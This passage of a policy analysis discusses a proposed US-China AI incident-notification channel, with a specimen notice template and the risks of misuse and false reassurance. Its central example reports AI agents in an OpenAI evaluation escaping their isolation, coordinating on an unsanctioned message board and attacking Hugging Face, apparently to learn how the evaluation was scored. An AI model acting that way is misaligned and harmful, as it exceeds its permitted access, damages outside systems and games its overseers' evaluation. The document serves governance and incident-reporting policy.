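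The negotiators seem to have known what was missing. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short. The two countries therefore planned to take up specific questions in November. The commentary lists what they should settle:

- what counts as a major risk, and which model behaviour is a serious loss of control
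- which incidents a state must report, and how soon
- what information it must share
- what happens if it fails to report

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new US-China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). By 17 November, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

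Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xiong reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xiong mentions neither a round of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel. The next day, Bessent described the understanding on human involvement in military operations, but no joint text appears to exist. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

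It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, Abiri still described it as due that month, and as of 5 December neither government appears to have announced a date or a result. Officials may have met quietly. The governments might also count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, because Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. If they missed the date, that is weak evidence of bad faith, since both had a crowded month. But they set the deadline themselves, so it would be reasonable to ask for an explanation. Trump and Xi have another opportunity in mid-December, when AsiaOne expects them to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

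### A specimen notification

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is a good test of what the channel should carry. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents that it had supposedly isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated its scores.

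The incident channel did not exist in July. If it had, Washington might have sent Beijing a short first notice and a fuller one after METR's investigation. In this example, the findings are METR's and the rest is illustrative.

| Field | First notice, July | Follow-up, August |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | US contact point, with a number to call back | Same |
| What happened | AI agents broke into computers that their developer does not control | Same |
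| Developer and activity | OpenAI; a cybersecurity evaluation | Same, with the exact model version |
| System affected | Hugging Face, which has users in many countries | Same, with any known effects in China |
| Scale | Unknown | About 1,200 agents communicated; about 700 joined the attack |
| Government involvement | None known; still checking | None found, with the name of the office that checked |
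| Apparent motive | Unknown | Mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored |
| Is it continuing? | Yes, no or unknown | When it stopped, and who stopped it |
| Who can stop it | OpenAI, and the US office that can give it orders | Same |
| Request | Keep server logs and call before responding | Send any evidence that contradicts this account |
| Next update | Within 24 hours | Answers to questions within 30 days |

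The first notice contains few facts, but it could prevent a serious mistake. A Chinese security team that saw hundreds of coordinated intruders from American computers might well suspect an American intelligence agency. A call within hours would give the team another explanation to consider, and the request to keep logs would help both sides test it.

Beijing would be right not to simply accept the explanation, because a government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same form and blame runaway software. The follow-up is stronger evidence because it draws on METR, which the American government does not control, and because Hugging Face has its own records. A state should therefore name its outside investigators in the notice and let the recipient question them. An incident inside a military laboratory would probably have no outside investigator.

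The case also shows why the threshold for sending a notice matters. OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States, so a rule that covered only harm in the other country might not have obliged Washington to send anything. A rule based on behaviour, such as one requiring a notice whenever AI agents get into systems outside their developer's control without permission, would have covered the break-in. Such a rule might produce many minor notices, but the two sides could put small cases in a monthly summary and telephone only about those that were still going on or had crossed a border.

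No register entry would have revealed the intrusion. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, and the Chinese, European and American records all leave out most work of that kind. Even if one of them had included the model, its entry would have described a product and its purpose, not what a thousand copies did together during a test in July.

### Why either side might refuse or misuse an exchange

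A Chinese official reading a draft template would probably ask how the US Commerce Department could use the answers. According to AsiaOne, the department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, including access to chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. A declaration that listed a company's chips, suppliers and cloud contracts would help American officials decide which company to restrict next. After the distillation accusations, even an honest answer about training data could lead to sanctions.

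The two governments could promise not to use exchanged data for sanctions, but neither could easily check whether the other had kept the promise. If the Commerce Department restricted a firm a month after China had declared the firm, the department could say it had learned the same facts from a supplier. Negotiators could avoid this problem by leaving hardware out of the first template, but they would then lose the part of the declaration that inspectors could check most easily.

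States have more to fear from the annex, because an exact list of the data centres that run military AI would give an enemy targets to bomb or hack at the start of a war. Beijing also knows that Trump ordered American intelligence in a June memorandum to prioritise foreign AI, so it has good reason to assume that American analysts will search everything it hands over for information they can use for other purposes. Washington has to assume the same about Chinese analysts.

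China's stated views fit some of these steps much better than others. In its 2021 paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, China warned of the "undermining of strategic mutual trust", so it has already accepted in writing one of the main reasons for confidence-building. In nuclear talks, however, Chinese officials have long prioritized openness about intentions over openness about numbers, and have argued that the states with the largest arsenals should go first. This position is consistent with a statement that AI must stay under human control, but not with a list of military systems. Beijing also objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up in AI, according to Lim and Kok, and it might see a detailed template as one of them.

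American secrecy would also be an obstacle. The US government has not published the framework for testing frontier models, and the June memorandum called for a classified annex on military AI. China could offer its list, which is already public, and then complain that Washington had sent no equivalent. The complaint would be partly fair, although the Chinese list leaves out military systems too. A new American register would probably need a law, and Trump has shown little interest in new rules. ChinaTechNews reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

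Either side could also abuse an exchange. It might send dozens of trivial notices to learn how quickly the other side responds, or ask for technical details of an intrusion so that it could repeat the method. A notice should therefore leave out how the agents broke in until the victim has repaired the weakness. Otherwise, the sender might give a rival a working attack on thousands of companies.

False reassurance is harder to guard against because it requires no bad faith. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival will have a serious AI incident this year, and that the rival would report one only half the time. If the year passes without a notice, the probability of an incident falls only to about 18 per cent. But a minister who hears that "the channel has been quiet" may conclude that nothing happened.

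If China and the United States used the template to exchange accurate lists of chatbots for five years, officials on both sides would get used to finding each other's declarations correct. They might then trust statements about military AI more, even though nobody had checked any. To guard against this, each declaration could carry a fixed paragraph naming what it leaves out, such as military systems and unreleased models, and officials could copy it into every summary they send to ministers.
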